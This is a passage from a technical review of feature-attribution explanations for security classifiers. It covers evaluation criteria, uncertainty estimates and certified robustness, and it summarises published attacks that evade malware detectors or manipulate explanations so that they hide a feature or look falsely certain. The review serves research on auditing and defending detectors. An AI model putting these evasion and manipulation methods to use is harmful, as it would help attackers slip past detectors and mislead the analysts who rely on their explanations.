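(The paper's summary gives 0.05 seconds for relevance propagation, but its figures for the four systems average 0.013. The times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP leave out the work of creating and classifying the altered copies.)

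Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation. The plain gradient is a weaker choice. It nearly matched Integrated Gradients on the two detectors with binary features, but on DAMD its accuracy score, where lower is better, was 0.858, compared with 0.499 for Integrated Gradients.

Descriptive accuracy is the only criterion that measures correctness, and like other deletion tests, it depends on the replacement value. Warnecke and colleagues mostly replaced features with zero, which favours any method that uses zero as its baseline. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies per input, very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. LIME's stability on DAMD was low, with an overlap of 0.04 between runs, but more copies would probably have raised the overlap.

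Stability in this sense means determinism, so a gradient scores a perfect 1.000 however easily an attacker can change it. Consistency belongs under robustness instead, as does the failure of correctness in which the prediction changes but the explanation does not. Robustness is the only criterion that Warnecke and colleagues did not test by experiment. They rated all six methods weak on it after reading the published attacks.

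None of the six criteria covers confidence. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) list certainty as a desirable property, but they mean that an explanation should reflect the model's certainty. None of their eight numerical measures tests this. They showed a security expert the scores several methods gave to the same sequence of log events. The scores differed, and the expert wanted to see confidence levels for the rankings before choosing between them.

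Completeness matters for security because an attacker may look for inputs that produce an empty explanation. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need some of their altered copies to land in the opposite class, and about 5 per cent can be enough. They make the copies by removing features. Malware often looks harmless once its suspicious features are gone, but a harmless app rarely looks malicious because something is missing. In Drebin+, 97 per cent of malicious apps reached the 5 per cent mark, compared with about 31 per cent of harmless ones. For one harmless app, SHAP returned nothing but zeros. (The paper also gives 24 and 33 per cent for the harmless apps, but 31 fits its total of 66.3 per cent of all apps without a proper explanation.)

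#### Two accurate detectors, two sets of reasons

Bhusal and colleagues trained their own PDF detector on the Mimicus data and listed each method's ten highest-ranked features for malicious files. Counting how many features each list shares with that of Integrated Gradients gives:

| DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | SHAP | GradientSHAP | Gradient | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
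| 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over random baselines. On these lists, SHAP is closer than GradientSHAP to the methods that rank features alike, although Bhusal and colleagues group GradientSHAP with those methods and describe SHAP as very different.

This Integrated Gradients list contains no JavaScript features, whereas the number of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations for Mimicus+. Warnecke and colleagues found JavaScript in 88 per cent of the malicious files and about 6 per cent of the harmless ones. Both sets of explanations could be correct, because two detectors with more than 99 per cent accuracy can rely on different features. If the explanations for Mimicus+ are correct, an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript.

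### When the smallest change is a whole feature

Attackers can't run the image attacks on these detectors unchanged. A pixel can change by one brightness level in 255, but an app either requests a permission or it doesn't, so the smallest change to a binary feature covers its full range. For DAMD and VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues expect that applying the existing attacks directly would break the program.

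In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) describe how an attacker can modify a malicious app while keeping it working. Removing a feature can easily disable the harmful function. Adding one is safer, because the attacker can request an unused permission or insert code that never runs. A defender can respond by ignoring such code, which forces the attacker to change code that does run.

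Take a detector with three binary features: permission to send text messages ($x_1$), access to the device's identity number ($x_2$) and an advertising library common in nuisance apps ($x_3$). It calls an app malicious when this score is positive:

$$f(x) = \max(3x_1,\,4x_3) + x_2 - 2$$

| | Features | Score | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients from zero | SHAP from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
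| Original app | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Library added | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) | (1.5, 1, 2.5) |

The app is malicious in both rows. Both gradient-based methods rank the text messages first before the attacker adds the library and give them zero afterward, so an analyst may decide that the app is only a nuisance. The library's 4 is also easy to misread, because removing the library would lower the score by only 1.

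Below $x_3=0.75$ the gradient stays at (3, 1, 0), so small steps don't change the explanation and an attack that follows gradients gets no guidance. An attack on images could jump to $x_3=0.8$ and count that as a success, but a real app either includes the library or doesn't, so $x_3$ can only be 0 or 1.

For binary inputs, the definition of consistency has to limit the number of features switched. If it instead limits the size of the change to a $\delta$ below 1, the only allowed version of an input is the input itself, and every deterministic method passes. Drebin has more than a million features, so an attacker has about a million ways to add one feature and about 500 billion ways to add two.

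#### Rules that tie features together

Features of network traffic constrain one another. The longest packet in a connection can't be shorter than the average one, and a connection that doesn't use TCP has no TCP flags. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that explanation methods break such rules. LIME generates artificial neighbouring records, and Integrated Gradients computes gradients at fractional values of features that can only be 0 or 1. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats traffic that cannot occur. Anders and colleagues exploited the same kind of dependence to plant false gradients. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a method queries only valid records, any two models that give the same responses to those queries receive the same explanation.

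They then adapted four methods to follow the rules more closely and tested them on four intrusion datasets. In six of 12 comparisons, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run. With the adapted version, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME chose its neighbours. The next table shows the average correlation for neural networks between the features' scores and the effect of replacing top-ranked features with their mean values.

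| | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Adapted | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

The adapted version of Integrated Gradients starts from a training record near the decision threshold and avoids fractional values of discrete features, but other points on its path may still break the rules for valid inputs.

SHAP came first in this test but last in the deletion test of Warnecke and colleagues, which used different data and replacement values. *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (Lukas and Garcia, 2024) also found no consistent winner among LIME, SHAP and two other query-based methods on encrypted traffic. With gradient-boosted trees, fooling the detector took an average of 35 changes when following SHAP's ranking, but only 27 when following a random one. Developers therefore need to test explanation methods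 again for each new detector.

The rules also weaken attacks on the classifier. With changes of up to 0.1 per feature, a multi-step gradient attack succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time. After El-Mahmoud and colleagues corrected the altered records to obey the rules, the rate fell to 58.8 per cent. The attacker in this experiment didn't anticipate the correction, and an attacker who searched only among valid records might do better.

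### Even attributions as a sign of a robust detector

Melis and colleagues used explanations to estimate how hard a detector is to evade. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.9 and classifies apps that score below 0 as harmless. An attacker who can add features with a weight of −1 needs only two to evade it, but needs at least eight if training caps the size of every weight at 0.25. A detector that spreads its weight over many features should therefore be harder to evade, and its attributions should be more even.

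One of their two measures of evenness divides the average size of the $m$ largest scores by the size of the largest:

$$\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

Scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 0.375, and four equal scores give 1. The other measure, $\mathcal{E}_1$, depends on how quickly the largest scores add up to the total. To measure robustness, Melis and colleagues attacked each detector by adding features to malware, then averaged how well it recognised the malware over increasing numbers of added features.

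The experiments used two collections of Android apps, Drebin (about 127,000 apps from 2010 to 2012) and Tesseract (about 130,000 from 2014 to 2016). Three of the five classifiers were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. One was linear, one was linear with capped weights (Sec-SVM), and one was non-linear (SVM-RBF). The table gives the correlation between robustness and $\mathcal{E}_1$, which was computed from Integrated Gradients.

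| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-RBF | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

For one app from the Plankton malware family, $\mathcal{E}_2$ was 26 per cent with SVM-RBF, where the attacker had to add 31 features, and 53 per cent with Sec-SVM, where the attacker had to add 39.

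Melis and colleagues call the connection strong. That is fair for SVM-RBF, but where the correlation is 0.18, evenness accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in robustness. They also report p-values below 0.01 for every classifier on Tesseract, although some of the values they list for ridge regression are only below 0.1. The evenness of the plain gradient was not a useful guide to robustness. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness never varies. For SVM-RBF, the correlation was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract.

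The study doesn't cover neural networks, and its attacks only add yes-or-no features. The attacks target the prediction, not the explanation, so the results don't show whether the explanations are consistent. Melis and colleagues suggest rewarding even attributions during training. For a linear classifier, this would even out the weights themselves, but a neural network might learn to produce even scores without becoming harder to evade, as the networks of Heo and colleagues learned to produce false maps.

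### Published attacks on new security data

Mia and Pritom repeated six published attacks on explanations, using datasets on phishing, network intrusion, malware and fraudulent shops. One was Kuppa and Le-Khac's I attack, which changes the explanation without changing the prediction. Mia and Pritom found no published code for it, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. The table gives an example result for each attack. The "protected feature" is one whose influence the attacker wants to hide.

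| Attack | Attacker alters | Method attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I attack, rebuilt | An input | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0% success on three datasets, 8% on the fourth |
| Data poisoning | Input data | SHAP | Rank correlation with the original stays above 0.92 |
| Output shuffling | The model's outputs | SHAP | Protected feature falls from second place to last |
| Scaffolding | The model | LIME, SHAP | Protected feature falls from third place out of LIME's top five |
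| Makrut | The model | LIME | Protected feature falls from first place to third |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's comparison data | SHAP | Protected feature's importance changes sign |

The I attack counted as a success if the class stayed the same and the explanation came very close to a chosen target. Mia and Pritom tried it on 50 inputs per dataset, which took from 1.9 to 22 hours. They put the original success rate at 97.5 per cent or more, a figure missing from Kuppa and Le-Khac's abstract. The one success they illustrate is weak, because the feature ranking barely changed (the correlation between before and after was 0.975) and the attack turned the length of a domain name, which is always a whole number, into a decimal.

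This failure doesn't refute the 2020 result, because the network and most of the data differ from those used in 2020, and the rebuilt attack may differ too. A shortage of adjustable features doesn't by itself explain the failure, since the shop data had only three numerical features to alter and produced the only successes, while the malware data had 28 and produced none.

Attackers who controlled the model or the explanation's comparison data did much better than those who could only alter inputs, but their success also had limits. Two variants of output shuffling failed to hide the protected feature, and in the Makrut example the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 82 to 77. All four of these attacks target LIME or SHAP, so they are evidence of what insiders can do in general, not of how gradient-based explanations behave under attack.

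### An index of explanation drift

Security teams often use decision trees instead of neural networks. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey compared random forests, which average many trees, with XGBoost, which sums small corrections from successive trees. They used four tabular datasets: phishing addresses, two sets of network records (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021).

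Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy under attack as the allowed change $\varepsilon$ grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) summarises how far the attributions drift over the same range. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in a feature's score, then

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

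The scores come from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, so the index offers a comparison and not a result about gradients.

| Dataset | Model | Robustness, ZOO attack | Robustness, Square Attack | ESI, ZOO attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
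| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

Square Attack showed that XGBoost is vulnerable, although ZOO has almost no success against it on three of the datasets. ZOO estimates a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, but most of these changes leave XGBoost's output unchanged, so the attack becomes little better than random noise. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help.

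Even the nearly random changes from ZOO shifted XGBoost's attributions. On the phishing data, accuracy barely fell, so most predictions survived while their explanations changed, which is a failure of consistency. The size of this failure is harder to judge, because the index divides the drift by its final value and so measures only how early the drift happens. Drift that grows steadily scores 0.5, whether it ends at 0.001 or at 10. XGBoost scored 0.056 on HIKARI-2021, exactly the score for drift that reaches its final level at the first of the nine steps. Its explanations had therefore moved about as far after a change of 0.03 standard deviations as after one of 0.3.

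Under Square Attack, the order of the two models reversed on HIKARI-2021. XGBoost scored 0.176 and the random forest 0.093, although XGBoost's average drift was about ten times as large. The drift comparison is rough because TreeSHAP reports the two models' scores in different units. In five ZOO runs with different random seeds, the random forest had the higher index every time on UNSW-NB15 but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT. The attacks also changed each feature independently, so some altered records could never occur in real traffic.

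Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, tested explanations under stricter rules and found some independent support for the random forest. Tolay altered only selected continuous features of traffic from smart devices, and kept a changed record only if its class stayed the same and the probability of an attack moved by no more than 0.05. The random forest's TreeSHAP explanations were again steadier overall. XGBoost mostly preserved the ranking and the signs, but its top features changed more often. However, explaining 5,000 records took 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

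These results may not hold for other explanation methods, because Elangovan and Ting found that changing the method alone can change how models rank by stability. Rajhans and Khawarey examined gradients directly only for a small neural network on the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data. On the phishing data, the features with the largest gradients also had the SHAP scores that drifted most.

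## Measuring how certain an explanation is

The security expert whom Bhusal and colleagues consulted wanted confidence levels before choosing between conflicting explanations. Most explanation methods don't provide them, so a user who sees a score of 0.4 can't tell whether another training run would have given 0.39 or −0.2.

Part of the difficulty is that "confidence" can refer to three different things:

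- The classifier's probability for its class concerns the prediction.
- The uncertainty of the attribution concerns the scores, and how far they may be from the values the user wants to know.
- The user's trust concerns the person. According to research that Dembinsky and colleagues cite, people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

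A high value for consistency, correctness or confidence does little to predict the other two. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) attacked images and compared the explanations before and after. For ordinary networks, the explanations were just as fragile on images where the attack barely changed the class probabilities as on the other images.

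*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reviews a separate line of research that uses attributions to show which features made a prediction uncertain. These attributions may themselves be uncertain.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Retraining is one source of uncertainty in an explanation, because many networks can fit the same data equally well. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* argues that explaining only one of them is too restrictive. Explanations can also depend on the baseline, the point where the Integrated Gradients path begins. For the function $x_1x_2$, the method gave the first feature an attribution of ½ or 0 depending on the baseline. Methods such as SmoothGrad add sampling noise. Near a winding decision boundary, two similar inputs with the same class may have very different explanations.

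More computation reduces only the sampling noise. Using four times as many noisy copies halves the standard error, but adding copies doesn't help determine which baseline to use.

Whether differences between retrained models should count as uncertainty in an explanation depends on the question. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know what a bank's model does. That model's weights are fixed, so an explanation of it can be right even if other training runs would have produced different explanations. A scientist who wants to know which genes predict a disease has more reason to worry, because an explanation from another training run might identify different genes.

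### Explaining many networks instead of one

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, turn any attribution method into one that reports its own spread. They start from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights $W$ instead of a single set. Given training data $D$, this distribution, the posterior, is

$$p(W\mid D)\;\propto\; p(D\mid W)\,p(W)$$

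The prior $p(W)$ states which weights are plausible before training, and $p(D\mid W)$ measures how well they fit the data. To explain an input, the user draws $T$ sets of weights, computes an attribution for each resulting network, and summarises the scores of each feature:

$$\bar A_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_i(x;W_t),\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(A_i(x;W_t)-\bar A_i\big)^2}$$

| Feature | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
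|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Feature a has the higher mean score, but its score could be positive or negative. Feature b almost certainly has a small positive score. With 100 networks, the mean for feature a would be much more precise, but the spread would probably stay near 0.35 because its score would still vary between networks.

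Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers approximate it. The simplest way uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. If dropout is left on after training, each pass through the network uses a slightly different set of weights. The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights. An ensemble takes more computation because it consists of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights.

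Bykov and colleagues computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, using 100 dropout samples per ImageNet picture. They reported percentiles for each pixel instead of a standard deviation. If a pixel is positive at the 5th percentile, about 95 per cent of the sampled networks give it a positive score. For a picture of a castle, the ordinary map also highlighted a lamppost, but the 5th-percentile map did not. For a picture of a horse, a watermark in the corner stayed positive at the 5th percentile, which is good evidence that the classifier had learned to rely on watermarks. In deletion tests on 1,000 digits and 300 photographs, the 5th-percentile maps identified the most important pixels better than the ordinary maps did.

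These percentiles apply to one pixel at a time. If each of 100 pixels were independently positive in 95 per cent of networks, all 100 would be positive in only 0.6 per cent of networks.

The follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), shows that for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, averaging the networks' maps gives the same result as explaining their average output. The average map therefore has a clear interpretation, but it may resemble none of the individual maps. For one picture of trousers, the sampled explanations fell into seven clusters, each with its own pattern.

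The follow-up also tested the percentiles on 10,000 images of digits pasted onto random photographs, where a correct map should highlight the digit. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. The second is the probability that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Map | Ensemble of 100 | Laplace | Dropout |
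|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.00 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.17 |
| Average | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.86 |

The 0.16 probably arises because percentiles mix relevance with spread. Suppose a digit pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and a background pixel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If both distributions are normal, their 5th percentiles are about −0.48 and −0.02, so the background pixel ranks higher. Their 95th percentiles are about 0.68 and 0.02, so the digit pixel ranks higher. The good ranking at the 95th percentile may therefore show only that the networks disagree most about the digit. The mean and spread are easier to interpret when reported separately.

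These uncertainty estimates depend on how good the approximate posterior is. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) describes the true posterior as having a very large number of separate peaks, most of them equivalent but some distinct. A bell curve around one peak leaves out the others and may understate the spread. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits the error into one part from the approximation and another from drawing finitely many samples. Drawing more samples reduces only the second part, and measuring the first requires a reference distribution that users rarely have.

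### Uncertainty near a winding boundary

A single fixed network can also have uncertain explanations. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, ask how much the explanation of one input reveals about the explanation of a neighbour. Their method, GPEC, assumes that it reveals less when the decision boundary between them is complicated. For two points $m$ and $m'$ on the boundary, it measures the shortest route along the boundary, $d(m,m')$, and defines their similarity as

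$$k(m,m')=e^{-\lambda d(m,m')}$$

For inputs off the boundary, it averages this similarity over boundary points, giving more weight to nearby ones. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions, then turns the similarities into a variance. With one explained neighbour of similarity $k$ and sampling noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in its explanation, the variance is

$$V = 1-\frac{k^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

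If two boundary points are 0.1 apart, with $\lambda=1$ and no noise, a straight boundary gives a $k$ of 0.90 and a variance of 0.18. If the boundary winds so much that the route between the points has length 1, $k$ falls to 0.37 and the variance rises to 0.86. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raises the two variances to 0.35 and 0.89, so the estimate reflects both the boundary's shape and the noise.

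Hill and colleagues tested GPEC by simplifying models with penalties on large trees or large weights and checking whether the reported uncertainty fell. They compared GPEC with BayesSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its own sampling error.

| Dataset | GPEC, no penalty → strongest | BayesSHAP, no penalty → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 |
| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 |
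| MNIST | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.025 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 → 0.028 | Not run |

GPEC clearly detects something on the tabular data that BayesSHAP misses. On MNIST, both methods' estimates fall by about two thirds, and on CIFAR-10, GPEC's estimates hardly change. Once trained, GPEC is much faster: 100 MNIST estimates took 13 seconds, compared with almost 12 hours for BayesSHAP.

The test shows that the number follows the complexity of the model, but not that an interval built from it would contain the right score at the stated rate. The boundary can also be a poor guide. Consider

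$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\big(1+0.01\sin(1000x_2)\big),$$

with a positive score meaning "malicious". The boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. At $x_1=1$, however, the derivative for $x_2$ swings between −10 and 10. GPEC's variance formula contains the positions of the explained inputs but not their scores, so even contradictory explanations nearby would not raise it.

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose a signal that takes less compute. They use the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, to predict which inputs will get unstable and unfaithful explanations, and send those inputs to explanation methods that need more compute.

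### Intervals with a stated coverage

Marx and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want an interval that contains the attribution of the best possible model with, say, 95 per cent probability, although nobody knows that model. They offer three ways to build one:

- The frequentist method considers every model whose training loss is close enough to the minimum, and reports the lowest and highest attribution among them.
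- The Bayesian method draws models from the exact posterior and takes percentiles of their attributions.
- The conformal method needs only a prior. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate artificial labels, trains a new model on them, and measures how far the new model's attribution is from the known one. After 100 rounds, the 96th smallest distance becomes the margin around the real model's attribution.

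They tested these on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 true linear models and generated 100 examples from each. The naive method in the table refits the model 100 times and reports the range of the resulting attributions.

| Method | Intervals containing the true attribution (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 50.7 | 0.25 |
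| Frequentist | 100.0 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian, prior with wrong mean | 75.1 | 0.86 |
| Conformal, prior with wrong mean | 98.7 | 1.06 |

Naive refitting, which resembles how many people would get error bars, missed the true value about half the time. The Bayesian interval fell well short of its target coverage when the prior had the wrong mean, but still contained the true value 96 per cent of the time when the variance was wrong. The conformal interval kept its coverage in both cases, though its guarantee also assumes that the true model comes from the stated prior.

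This assumption is hard to defend for neural networks, since nobody knows a realistic distribution for millions of weights. Marx and colleagues computed conformal intervals for networks trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST digits, using DeepLIFT-based SHAP scores. The intervals narrowed quickly and were negligible at 10,000 examples. This experiment cannot show whether the intervals were accurate, because the true attributions are unknown.

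### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Naive refitting failed because the refits shared a bias. Suppose only the first of two nearly identical features matters. A linear model trained with a penalty on large weights tends to divide the weight between them in every refit, so the results agree closely but underestimate the first feature's importance.

In an even simpler case, $x_2$ is always 0 in the dataset, so every function $x_1+cx_2$ fits equally well. Refitting with a penalty on large weights gives $c=0$ each time, and the zero spread gives the impression that the slope in $x_2$ is known. By contrast, a Bayesian with a standard normal prior for $c$ reports a standard deviation of 1, because the data don't constrain $c$, and the frequentist interval is as wide as the class of models allows.

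The explanation method can also create agreement between networks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) reports low uncertainty for Guided Backpropagation, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Guided Backpropagation's maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image classifier. If a map depends mostly on the edges in the picture, different networks will produce similar maps whatever they have learned. A poor baseline has the same effect, since every network in the ensemble uses it.

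### Checking a stated uncertainty

The most direct test is to count how often the intervals contain the true answer on synthetic models where that answer is known, like those of Marx and colleagues. But these models are usually linear or other simple functions, and good coverage on them doesn't guarantee good coverage on a deep network.

Researchers could test the intervals on real networks by retraining. They would build 90 per cent intervals from one group of networks, train a second group, and count how many of the second group's scores fall inside. If only 60 per cent do, the intervals understate the variation between training runs. If 90 per cent do, the intervals describe that variation well, but the test would miss a bias common to both groups. A score outside its interval isn't necessarily an error, since the second network may really use different features.

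In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) used less demanding tests, based on the idea that an explanation's stated uncertainty should rise when the network's weights are randomised or it is trained on random labels. They combined four ways of estimating uncertainty with Guided Backpropagation and LIME on housing data. Only ensembles passed every test. Flipout, another approximation of the posterior, reported less uncertainty as more layers were randomised.

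On CIFAR-10, they instead checked whether the uncertainty maps changed, and concluded that dropout with Integrated Gradients passed. But in their example, the mean and the spread both faded to almost blank. That looks like a failure by the original rule, because a user would see very little uncertainty for a network with random weights. Dividing the spread by the mean might have given a fairer comparison.

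*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) measures certainty without needing true attributions. Its explanation is a set of features that should be enough to reproduce the model's prediction, at a confidence level the user chooses. Anyone can check whether it does by running the model. The confidence level doesn't measure how accurate the score of any single feature is.

### What an attacker can do to the error bars

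An attacker could make a false explanation look certain, or make a correct one look so uncertain that the analyst ignores it. Three networks of the form $\max(x_1,\,x_2+c)$, with $c$ equal to −0.002, 0 and 0.002, show how little it may take:

| Input | Gradients of the three networks | Mean | Standard deviation per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
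| (1.000, 1.001) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.58 |
| (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The explanation in the last row is the reverse of the one in the first, yet the ensemble shows no uncertainty in either row. The spread reveals uncertainty only in a narrow strip around the kink, and an attacker can move the input past that strip. An attacker who wants to discredit the explanation can instead move the input into the strip.

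A company that owns the system has easier ways to make a false explanation look certain. Heo and colleagues retrained single networks to produce false maps, and the company could do the same to every member of an ensemble. The members would then agree on the false map. The company could also choose the approximation that gives the narrowest intervals.

The closest experiments attacked only the mean explanation and did not test its error bars. Carbone and colleagues attacked averaged explanations from Bayesian networks on 500 test images per dataset, using methods that included the top-k and targeted attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. Under attack, the averaged maps kept clearly more of their top pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than the maps of ordinary networks or of networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but the improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest.

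They also prove that averaging cancels the part of the gradient that points away from the data manifold, the part Anders and colleagues manipulated. The proof assumes unlimited data and an infinitely wide network, which may explain the weaker result on CIFAR-10. They avoided dropout, the approximation Bykov and colleagues used in 2020, because its uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to capture the full posterior.

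*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also attacks statistically smoothed maps, including with an attacker who knows about the smoothing. No published experiment appears to test an attack on the stated spread of a gradient-based attribution. Such an experiment would need to count how often the intervals still contain a known correct score after the attack, and how often the intervals that miss it stay narrow.

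## Training and certificates that limit how far an explanation can move

When an attack on an explanation fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one input by proving that no change to the input within a stated radius can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. Developers can also train a network so that its explanations tend to move less, but this doesn't prove anything about a particular input. Both approaches aim to make explanations consistent, which doesn't make them correct.

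### Certifying the top features

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, gave the first certificate for top-k overlap. They used randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying classifiers that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the outputs. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely coincide, so the average can't change quickly. Let $p(x)$ be the average of any score between 0 and 1 under normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

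$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\Phi^{-1}(p(\tilde{x}))\big| \;\le\; \frac{\|x-\tilde{x}\|}{\sigma}$$

The function $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, so $\Phi(0)=0.5$ and $\Phi(0.67)=0.75$. An attacker who moves the input by $\rho$ can lower one pixel's score and raise another's by at most $\rho/\sigma$ standard deviations each. With $\rho/\sigma=0.2$, a pixel that averages 0.80 still ranks above every pixel that averages 0.67 or less.

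To guarantee that at least 7 of the top 10 pixels stay in the top 10, it is enough to prove that the top 7 stay ahead of every pixel ranked 13th or lower. If 6 or fewer of the original ten remained, at least 4 would have dropped out, including at least one of the top 7, and newcomers would have replaced them. Ranks 11 and 12 can supply only 2 newcomers, so a pixel ranked 13th or lower would have overtaken one of the top 7. In general, an overlap of at least $i$ out of $K$ is guaranteed if the top $i$ pixels stay ahead of every pixel ranked $2K-i$ or lower.

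Ordinary SmoothGrad, with absolute gradients rescaled to a maximum of 1, gave no useful guarantee. With the usual 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, two scores must differ by 0.79 to allow for sampling error alone. Using 8,192 copies made the error manageable, but the bounds were still too weak, probably because a few extreme pixels set the scale and the rest have scores near zero. Levine and colleagues therefore set a fixed share of pixels, those with the highest scores, to 1 in each noisy copy and the others to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it is in the top group. This version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, produced useful certificates. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) later tightened the bound and reports about 10 per cent better robustness. Levine and colleagues judged the quality of their maps by eye and did not test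 correctness.

### A vote for every pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 70 per cent doesn't tell a doctor which pixels are safe to rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, in four steps:

1. Compute the attribution and label the top $K$ per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. Add noise with $\sigma=0.15$ to the image and repeat the labelling, for 100 noisy copies.
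3. Count the votes for each pixel. If its label holds in reliably more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of copies, certify the label. Otherwise abstain and colour the pixel grey.
4. Compute the radius, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.67\approx0.10$.

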